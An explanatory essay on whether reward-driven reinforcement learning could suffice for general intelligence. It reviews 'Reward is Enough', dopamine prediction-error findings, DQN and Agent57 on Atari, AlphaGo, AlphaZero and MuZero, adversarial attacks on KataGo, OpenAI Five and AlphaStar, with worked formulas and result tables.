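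Silver and colleagues also changed what generality means. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up performance over a vast number of separate environments and gives most of the weight to simple ones. Silver and colleagues instead expect general intelligence to come from a single reward in one environment, if that environment is as complex as the natural world. On this view, a large collection of simple games could be a poor substitute for one complex environment.

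TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that the paper repeatedly asserts that behaviour is consistent with reward maximization instead of offering specific evidence. The complaint has force, because if an agent earned a great deal of reward without developing language, a defender could reply that its environment was not rich enough to require language. Without an independent way to determine which abilities an environment requires, it is hard to see what result would count against the hypothesis.

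Some critics who reject the overall thesis accept parts of it. *Scalar reward is not enough* agrees that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and even a basic form of language. It questions whether a single reward could also produce transfer to new tasks or subtler uses of language, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust. An agent that has only seen one reward signal has little information to guide it when the signal changes.

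### From the best behaviour to behaviour a learner can find

Even if the greatest possible reward requires intelligence, an agent can earn a fair amount without it. A pebble collector that has learned to search the nearest beach gets a steady reward. Starting a company would bring in far more pebbles, but only after a long series of steps that earn no reward. This is the sparse-reward problem again, since random variations on beachcombing will not produce a company.

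Silver and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They argue that if an agent can keep improving its reward, it must eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly demands. But they don't guarantee how much experience that would take, and they accept that learning can fail in specially constructed environments. They offer only a conjecture that powerful RL agents will become intelligent in practice. This conjecture is the part of the argument closest to the sufficiency claim, and it has the least support.

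Proponents of reinforcement learning answer the worry that reward carries too little information by saying that an agent can also learn by estimating future reward, predicting its observations, or watching other agents. This is reasonable, but it somewhat weakens their case, because the more an agent learns by prediction, the less its success shows about reward.

The conjecture is also weaker than the sufficiency claim in that it allows human data. The environment can contain people, and Silver and colleagues mention teachers and libraries among the things that shape a human mind. An agent that learned to read in a library would fit their account, though it would depend on human knowledge about as much as a language model does.

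"Reward is enough" rejected learning from a fixed collection of data as a complete route. Prediction alone does not tell an agent what to do, and imitating people may not take it much beyond what people already do. A large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, the paper said, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. It cited GPT-3 as a success of language modelling, but said that modelling text would probably not be enough to produce the full range of language abilities.

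### Dopamine as a learning signal

The argument from brains starts from a match between an algorithm and recordings of nerve cells. The algorithm, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimated values of states much as Q-learning corrects those of actions. The gap between what the agent expected and what it got is called the prediction error, written δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) the value of the state the agent was in, V(s′) the value of the state it has reached, and γ the discount.

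Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected this equation to dopamine in their 1997 paper *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. Schultz had recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. An unexpected drop made the cells fire in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a signal such as a light came before the juice, the burst moved to the light, and the juice had little effect. If the light came on but no juice followed, the cells fired less than usual when the juice was due.

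The equation gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the juice produces an error of 1 before learning, when every value is 0. After learning, the light has a value of 1. Its unexpected appearance produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, the expected juice produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and missing juice produces 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Researchers had developed the method with computers in mind, so such a close match in a monkey's brain was striking.

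In 2020 DeepMind researchers and neuroscientists at Harvard extended the comparison in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*. Ordinary value learning estimates the average future reward, while distributional RL, a newer variant that had improved results on Atari games, estimates the whole range of likely rewards. One way to do this is to keep many estimates, some optimistic and some pessimistic. If the brain did the same, a medium-sized reward should raise the firing of some dopamine cells and lower that of others. The researchers found this pattern in recordings from mice that received rewards of unpredictable size, and they could reconstruct the approximate spread of rewards from the cells' responses.

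Both results are good evidence that brains use something like RL, and the later one is especially persuasive because the idea came from machine learning and led to a new prediction about cells. But they concern how an animal learns what to expect and what to pursue. They don't show that reward produced an animal's ability to see or a person's ability to speak. A brain could use dopamine to choose among actions while learning most of what it knows about the world in other ways. Legg's 2009 forecast assumed a similar split between an RL system and the cortex.

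### How much evolution builds in

Animals look like proof that an agent can start with no labelled data and become intelligent by acting in the world. In the 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel made this argument to Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and asked why AI should not learn from scratch in the same way.

Karpathy answered that animals do not start from scratch. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Evolution has built the ability in, and much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing. Karpathy thought that animals use RL mostly for motor skills, and that people rarely use it for tasks such as solving problems. Since nobody knows how to rerun evolution, he regarded pretraining on internet text as a crude but practical substitute that provides a starting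 point from which RL can work.

Patel replied that the genome is too small to contain an adult's knowledge. A human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each. The brain has on the order of a hundred trillion connections, so the genome could supply less than a thousandth of a bit for each. Evolution must therefore provide mainly an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, which the animal uses during its life. A language model's parameters, by contrast, store a great deal of knowledge directly.

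Karpathy largely agreed about the genome and accepted that it must encode learning algorithms. But he argued that pretraining gives a network both facts and general procedures, such as those for learning from examples in its prompt. He thought the facts might even get in the way, and that researchers should try to remove some of them and keep the procedures.

The reply is a good argument against the idea that animals are born with a finished mind, but a weaker defence of learning from scratch. A small genome can still specify a great deal of useful structure, as the zebra shows, and 750 megabytes is a lot of room for a learning algorithm and the biases that make it efficient. Patel's point also does not establish that the evolved algorithm is RL. It could be mostly prediction, with reward directing what the animal does.

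*Reward is enough* had already conceded that animals have some knowledge they did not learn in their own lifetimes. Its example is a newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. The paper attributes such knowledge to evolution in animals and to design in machines, and suggests that reproductive success can itself count as a reward. If it does, reward may well have produced intelligence, but this took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. The "enough computing power" in the sufficiency claim could then mean more than any laboratory will ever have. If reproductive success does not count, no animal is an example of intelligence learned from reward alone, and a laboratory that wants to avoid human data needs another source for what the gazelle is born with.

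## Atari and board games: one algorithm for many games, and learning by self-play

DeepMind first used old video games to try to show that a machine could acquire many skills through reward-driven learning. Mathematical arguments and recordings from animal brains could make this route to intelligence look plausible, but they could not show a machine learning that way. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same design of neural network on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. Their program, a deep Q-network or DQN, received the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended, and the list of joystick actions. It had no built-in description of a ball, a wall or an enemy.

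### How a deep Q-network learns

An Atari screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide. DQN's software turns the picture grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so the network's input is the last four frames, or 28,224 numbers. The network has one output for each action the game allows (4 to 18, depending on the game), and each output estimates that action's Q-value. One pass therefore gives the values of all the actions, and the agent usually takes the one with the highest value. All its actions are random at the start of training, and the share of random actions falls to one in ten over the first million frames.

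Training applies the Q-learning correction to the network's parameters instead of to a table. Scores vary widely between games, so Mnih and colleagues counted every gain during training as 1 and every loss as −1. They could then use the same learning settings for all seven games, but the agent could no longer distinguish a large gain from a small one.

Q-learning with a neural network can become unstable, partly because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the agent currently favours moving left, almost all its new data come from the left side of the screen, and the network may adapt to that side and forget the other. Experience replay reduces this problem. The agent stores its recent experience, up to a million frames, and each update uses a batch of 32 steps picked at random. Each batch mixes many situations and stages of the agent's past behaviour, and the agent can learn from the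 same step more than once.

Another source of instability is that the network helps to set its own targets. In the earlier Q-learning example, with a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 and a best next value of 5 gave a target of 5.5. An update that raises the estimate for the current situation will probably raise it for the next one too, because the two screens look alike. If the value of the next action rises to 5.4, the target rises to 5.86, so the target moves up along with the estimate. The version of DQN that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 computed its targets with a second copy of the network, called a target network. The copy's parameters stay fixed while the first network learns, and the training program periodically replaces it with a fresh copy. *Back to Basics* (2018) credits the *Nature* paper with popularizing this approach to learning from raw images.

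### Comparing the scores with people's

Raw scores are hard to compare, since 168 points is excellent in Breakout and very poor in Seaquest. Researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0% on this scale, and matching the human player gets 100%. In Breakout, random play earned 1.2 points, an expert human earned 31, and DQN averaged 168. DQN's normalized score is therefore (168 − 1.2) ÷ (31 − 1.2), or about 560%. The same calculation gives very uneven results across the seven games in the 2013 paper.

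| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

The mean of the last column is 143%, but the median is 53%, and DQN lost to the human on four of the seven games. Mnih and colleagues explained that the three games with the worst results require long-term strategy. The human scores are medians after about two hours of play on each game, while DQN trained on 10 million frames per game, or at least 46 hours at the console's 60 frames a second.

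The 2015 version extended the test to 49 games, with a new network trained from scratch for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the design and training procedure stayed the same, but a network trained for one game could not play another well. Many readers still took the result as a sign of generality. An AGI, as usually defined, would have to be a single agent, whereas DeepMind had one algorithm that could produce many specialists. The same distinction applies to its later programs AlphaZero and MuZero.

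### Montezuma's Revenge and the cost of all 57 games

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross ledges, climb ladders and avoid a skull before reaching the first object that scores any points. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues note in *Agent57* (2020) that in games like this an agent may need hundreds of actions before its first reward. If it needed only 20 correct choices in a row from 18 possible actions, random play would succeed about once in 10²⁵ attempts. The real game is more forgiving because many routes work, but random play still almost never finds the reward, so Q-learning has nothing to spread back to earlier moves.

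Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, worked around the problem by starting the agent's practice from points in the game that human players had reached. Their agent did substantially better than earlier ones on Montezuma's Revenge and on Private Eye, another game with sparse reward. The solution was practical, but it relied on human play, which should be unnecessary if the sufficiency claim is true.

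More computing power did not always solve the problem either. MuZero, the DeepMind program described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), set records on many Atari games after training on 20 billion frames of each, but it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human testers averaged 4,753.

DeepMind's Agent57 was the first deep RL agent to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard collection, and it did so without human demonstrations. It adds a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

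total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The bonus is larger when the screen differs from what the agent has seen earlier in the same episode or in training as a whole. An agent with β near zero concentrates on the score, but a higher β leads it to explore rooms that earn no points. Agent57 trains 32 policies with different values of β and different discounts. At the start of each episode a controller picks one, favouring those that have recently scored well.

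The discount mattered most in Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the time taken, with a five-second penalty for every missed gate. With a discount of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 1,000 steps later is weighted at about 0.00004 of its size, so missing a gate seems to make no difference. With a discount of 0.9999, the weight is about 0.90. But long-delayed rewards make the returns noisier, so the agent needs more experience to learn from them.

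Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames. The last game it passed, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the human scores may underestimate what people can do, and that all current algorithms were far from optimal in some games. MuZero had a higher average human-normalized score than Agent57, 5,662% against 4,766%, but beat the benchmark on only 51 games.

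Later agents needed far less experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports results for an agent called MEME after 200 million frames, about 39 days of play. MEME scored higher on Asterix and Asteroids than Agent57 had after 90 billion frames, but its score on Alien was only about a sixth of Agent57's.

The Atari results give the sufficiency claim some support, since better exploration and more experience eventually led to success on all 57 games. However, researchers had known for years which games their agents failed at, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested each of their improvements on ten of the hardest. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the method would do on an unfamiliar game.

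### AlphaGo's two networks

Chess programs had long estimated who was ahead by counting pieces. That doesn't work in Go, where professionals often judge a position by feel. Ioannis Antonoglou, who helped build AlphaGo, explains in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* how DeepMind used neural networks to judge positions instead.

AlphaGo's policy network suggested promising moves. It was trained on professionals' games and then improved through self-play with a policy-gradient method. The improved network then played many games against itself, and a value network learned from these to predict the winner from any position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search possible continuations, assuming that its opponent would also choose good moves.

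AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. The most famous move, the 37th of the second game, looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and Antonoglou recalls that the team also thought it was an error. According to Hassabis, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. In the fourth game, AlphaGo's evaluation treated Lee's 78th move as a mistake, the program failed to answer it properly, and Lee won. Antonoglou says that DeepMind then built tests for such blind spots and got rid of them with a larger network, more self-play and better algorithms.

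AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned without human games. It began with random play and used a single network with two outputs, one for moves and one for the likely winner. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. For people who believed that AGI would not need human data, this was much better evidence than the original AlphaGo.

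### One move through the training loop

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero improve by using a network to guide a search and then training the network on the results. Suppose AlphaZero is playing itself and has three sensible moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It also estimates the outcome at 0.1, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

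The program then tries out continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The search prefers moves that have led to good evaluations, that the network thinks probable, and that it has not tried often. A simplified version of the rule picks the move with the highest value of

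Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where Q is the average evaluation after the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c controls how much the search explores. After 100 simulations, with c at 1.25, the figures might look like this:

| Move | P | Tries so far | Average evaluation | Priority for the next simulation |
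|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

The network gave A a higher probability, but B has done better, so the next simulation tries B. After 800 simulations the search might have tried A 160 times, B 600 times and C 40 times. Dividing by 800 gives new probabilities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The program picks its move at random with these probabilities, so it will probably play B.

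The game continues in this way, with the same network choosing moves for both sides. Suppose the player who chose B wins. Training then moves the network's probabilities for that position from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, so it will give B a higher probability next time. Training also moves the network's estimate of the outcome from 0.1 towards the actual result of 1. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn provides better targets for training.

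This also eases the credit assignment problem, because the search gives the network a detailed correction for every move, even in games it loses. But the search needs a way to predict what would happen after moves that nobody has played.

### Removing game-specific design and the rules

AlphaGo Zero had some features specific to Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so the program turned each position into eight training examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections, because pawns in chess and shogi move in only one direction. It also allowed for draws. As with Atari, each game had a separately trained network.

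| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the more promising moves. Training was this fast because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Generating the games for the full nine hours of chess training would have taken one of the 5,000 chips more than five years.

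AlphaZero's search used the exact rules of the game to work out the position after each possible move. MuZero replaced the rules with a learned model in three parts. The first turned the screen or board into an internal state, a set of numbers. The second predicted the next state and the immediate reward from that state and a possible action. The third predicted good moves and the eventual outcome from a state. Earlier learned models had often tried to predict every pixel of the next screen. MuZero trained its model to predict only the quantities needed for planning, so it could ignore details that didn't affect the choice of action.

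MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go, with less computation for each position in the search, and matched its superhuman level at chess and shogi. The same method played Atari games, which have no opponent and give rewards along the way. On Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with ordinary Q-learning but kept the network size and the amount of training the same. The Q-learning version improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Both versions had the same reward, so the difference came from how they learned from it.

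MuZero learned without rules only in a limited sense. It still received the list of legal moves for its current position, and the games it learned from followed the real rules and ended with the real result. Its learned model replaced the rules only inside the search, and someone still had to supply a game that the program could play as often as necessary.

### The argument from self-play

Self-play avoids the problem that made Montezuma's Revenge difficult. Even if two players place stones at random, a game of Go eventually ends with a winner, so even the first games provide something to learn from. A strong opponent would be less useful to a beginner. If a beginner beats a master once in 10,000 games, each result carries on average about 0.0015 bits of information, because the beginner almost always loses. A game between equal players carries one bit, the most that a win-or-lose result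 can.

OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) presents environments with competing agents as stepping stones to AGI because an agent competing with its own clones faces a challenge that exactly matches its skill, and there is always pressure to improve, however capable it becomes. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), written after a success at that video game, says that a supervised learning system "can only be as good as" its training data, whereas in self-play the data improve along with the agent.

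If this is right, skill could grow far beyond the human level without any human data, which is the main promise of the sufficiency claim. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes simulated robots that learned to tackle, duck and fake by pursuing simple goals, such as pushing an opponent out of a ring. Based on these robots and the Dota 2 results, OpenAI expected self-play to be "a core part of powerful AI systems".

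AlphaZero is excellent evidence that self-play works in some games, but self-play only rewards winning the game being played. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so further practice teaches them nothing. Go is deep enough to keep a learner improving for a very long time, but playing it produces only more Go problems, not problems in medicine or engineering. Self-play would lead to general intelligence only if someone found a game that required general intelligence to play well.

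### Conditions that board games satisfy

A program can use the rules of Go to determine the winner easily and without dispute, but no similar rules determine which of two essays or business plans is better. A designer can ask a person or another program to judge, but then the learner improves at satisfying the judge, so the judge's standards limit how good the result can be.

Board games also run quickly and exactly on a computer. If AlphaZero's 21 million Go games had been played one after another in the physical world, at an hour each, they would have taken about 2,400 years. MuZero showed that an agent can learn the model it uses for planning, which reduces the need for an exact simulator inside the search. But it still needed a vast amount of experience, and nobody can restart a company or a medical treatment millions of times to collect it.

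Self-play has its best theoretical support in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such games have an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and idealized forms of self-play provably converge to it. In cooperative tasks, learning to work well with copies of oneself does not guarantee working well with anyone else. For example, if copies of one driving program learn together on an empty road network, they may all settle on the left-hand side, which works perfectly until they meet people who drive on the right. Amplify Partners' *Self play and autocurricula in the age of agents* quotes a similar point from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for programs that play poker and Diplomacy. Brown thinks self-play suits contests between two opposed players but is far more difficult to apply to practical problems outside games.

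### What DeepMind's researchers built in

DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero described the program as starting "*tabula rasa*" (from a blank slate). The New York University psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that its designers had built in a great deal, including the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, and the special treatment of rotations and reflections. They had also used convolutional layers, which make it easy for a network to recognize the same pattern in different places. Many of the researchers had worked on the original AlphaGo, and one of them, Fan Hui, was a former European Go champion.

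Marcus pointed out that DQN was much closer to a blank slate, since it had no tree search and no game rules. He guessed that DQN would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed its success partly to the extra structure. MuZero later weakened this objection by learning a substitute for the rules, but it kept the tree search and the convolutional layers, and its designers still encoded moves differently for each board game.

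Later evidence supports Marcus on convolution. He had said it would be astonishing if a version of the program without convolution, or something that did the same work, performed as well after comparable training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that relies much less on convolution. Their program learned more slowly than a convolutional one and was weaker with the same amount of computation per move, though it still reached the level of top human players when it searched extensively.

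This weakens the inference from AlphaZero to AGI, though it doesn't refute the sufficiency claim as worded, which rules out dependence on human data but allows human design such as tree search. DeepMind's researchers knew that looking ahead through legal moves would help in Go because people had been writing game programs that way for decades. Nobody knew as much about what to build into an agent that has to deal with the whole world.

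### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

If self-play always provides a suitable opponent, a program that has played millions of games against itself should have few serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

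The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A Go player might dismiss this as a technicality, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate collapsed only one move before the capture.

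The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that made KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet the adversary lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. The attack worked even when the researcher gave the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

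These results contradict the assumption that Go players can be ranked in a single order of skill. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The results also cast doubt on Antonoglou's account that more self-play and larger networks had removed AlphaGo's blind spots. Wang and colleagues report that an adversary trained by another research group against a replica of AlphaZero won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

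KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it found a variation and won 47% of games against the defended program. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More practice on known attacks.** They attacked a version of KataGo from May 2024 that had been through much more of this training. A new ring attack won 56% of games, even when KataGo searched heavily.
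- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting, using less than 5% of its training compute, but only 4% when KataGo searched more deeply.
- **A different kind of network.** The vision transformer lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack, so convolution was not the cause.

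The defences did make attacks harder, and a much larger programme of this kind might still succeed. But a human beginner can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation, while KataGo kept failing on slight variations after training on many examples. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, although they do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. In self-play, a player always faces an opponent of equal strength, but that opponent shares its misunderstandings and never exploits them. The games may therefore present too narrow a range of problems, even if their difficulty is right.

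One possible remedy is to train against a population of different opponents, including some designed to find weaknesses. This takes more computing power than ordinary self-play. DeepMind had already tried it on a larger scale for the video game StarCraft II.

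## Dota 2, StarCraft II and the robot hand: what more computing power bought

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, and a game rarely lasts more than a few hundred moves. After AlphaGo, DeepMind and OpenAI turned to tasks without these advantages. OpenAI chose Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five each defend a base and try to destroy the other's. DeepMind chose StarCraft II, in which each player runs an economy, builds an army and directs units, sometimes hundreds of them, in real time. OpenAI also trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube.

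### Why the laboratories chose these tasks

In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players see only the area near their own units and buildings, so they have to guess what the opponent is doing elsewhere. Both games also involve far more decisions than board games, with far more options at each one. The figures below for chess, Go and Dota 2 come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), and those for StarCraft II come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues).

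| Game | Decisions per game | Options at each decision | View of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 80 | about 35 | complete |
| Go | about 150 | about 250 | complete |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 | partial |
| StarCraft II | thousands | about 10²⁶ | partial |

The robot hand was hard for another reason. Whether a finger turns a face of the cube or knocks the cube to the floor depends on friction, the springiness of the plastic, and small delays in the motors. No simulation gets all of these exactly right, and a real hand is too slow and fragile to practise for thousands of years.

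When OpenAI (2018) announced its Dota 2 program, it said it hoped that systems able to solve complex video games "will be highly general, with applications outside of games". This is close to the order claim, that the practical path to AGI starts with games and widens from there. OpenAI also picked Dota 2 because it expected existing methods to fail. Many researchers thought such long games would require new ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of an agent sets subgoals for another. But OpenAI ended up using an algorithm its own researchers had published the year before.

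### Proximal policy optimization

That algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a policy-gradient method. Most such methods use each batch of experience for only one small update. Repeating the update on the same batch would save experience, but it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found a simple way to limit the damage. Training repeats these steps:

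1. Many copies of the current policy act in the environment, and the program records what they observe, do and earn.
2. For each action, the program estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse things went than the value function had predicted.
3. The program goes over the recorded actions several times in small batches, raising the probability of those with a positive advantage and lowering the rest.
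4. Once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion, usually about 20%, training gets no further credit for moving it the same way.
5. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy collects a new one.

If r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, A is the advantage and ε is the limit, training tries to maximize the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

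where "clip" replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 2, with ε at 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes r equal to 1.2 and the expression equal to 2.4. Raising it to 0.15 makes r equal to 1.5, but the expression stays at 2.4, so there is nothing to gain from the larger change. If updates for other situations have accidentally pushed the probability down to 0.05, the expression falls to 1.0. The formula doesn't clip changes in the wrong direction, so training still has a reason to correct them.

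Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the changes. PPO learned faster than a more complicated rival, ACER, on most of 49 Atari games, but ACER had the better final score on 28 of them and PPO on 19. PPO appealed mainly because it was easy to program and worked on many kinds of task without much adjustment.

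### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played Dota 2 with five copies of one network, each controlling one of the team's characters, called heroes. The network had about 159 million parameters and a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. Thousands of processors ran games between copies of the program at about half normal speed. The program played against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest, which made it less likely to forget how to beat earlier strategies.

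The training run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, but because of restarts and reversals, only 180 days of training counted towards the final program. OpenAI (2019) put the program's total experience at about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years for each of those days. Each update used between one and three million time steps. By the time of its most famous match, the program had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take 50, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. This figure covers only the chips that adjusted the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing the actions in them.

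On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let anyone play against it online for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it. Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win if the human team gave up, but without those 3,140 games the win rate is still 99.0%. This was a milder test than the one KataGo failed, because nobody trained a program specifically to find OpenAI Five's weaknesses.

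OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game professionals play. It could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and its developers removed items that let a player control several units at once. The program received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of the picture on the screen, so it could take in everything visible at once, whereas a person has to click around the map. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the usual human time of about 250.

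OpenAI Five used no human games and started from random parameters, yet it reached the level of the world champions. This makes it better evidence for the sufficiency claim than the original AlphaGo. But people supplied a lot of knowledge in other forms. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy and in what order heroes learned their abilities. Team members who knew the game also wrote a list of useful things, such as collecting gold and killing enemies, and rewarded the program for each of them as well as for winning.

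That list mattered because winning is a sparse reward in a game of 20,000 decisions. OpenAI had trained an earlier program on a simpler one-against-one version of the game, rewarding it only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly than with a detailed reward, and it reached the level of semi-professionals but not that of OpenAI's best one-against-one program. But a designer can write a detailed reward only for a task that people already understand well.

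### AlphaStar and its human start

DeepMind took a different approach to StarCraft II, starting with recordings of human games. Its researchers already expected such recordings to help get reinforcement learning started when they introduced the game as a research environment in *StarCraft II* (2017). AlphaStar, the program that followed, first learned to predict what human players would do next. DeepMind (2019) reported that an early version trained only in this way won 95% of its games against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent.

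Reinforcement learning came next, and ordinary self-play was not enough. StarCraft II resembles rock-paper-scissors on a huge scale, since an army that crushes one kind of opponent may be helpless against another. A program that only plays itself can go round in circles, learning to beat its latest strategy while forgetting how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a league of twelve agents:

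- **Three main agents**, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone and played most often against the opponents that gave them trouble.
- **Three main exploiters** played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- **Six league exploiters** looked for strategies that the whole league handled badly.

The league kept frozen copies of its agents as extra opponents and grew to almost 900 players. Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialized chips. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's official server, with limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could view at once. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. The version trained only to imitate people ranked above 84%.

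AlphaStar still could not beat the very best players, as Rock Paper Shotgun noted in *We spoke to Google about their AI*. The matches were also anonymous, so opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that their test did not measure how well AlphaStar would perform against someone who played it repeatedly.

To find out how much the human games mattered, they trained smaller versions on one map with one race. The ratings below use Elo, a system from chess. The game's own "Very Easy" opponent scored 418, and "Elite" 603.

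| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from a human start | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, also guided by strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program was weaker than the easiest opponent in the table that actually plays. Training it by imitation and then switching to reinforcement learning scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Most of the later improvement came from continuing to use human play as a guide throughout training.

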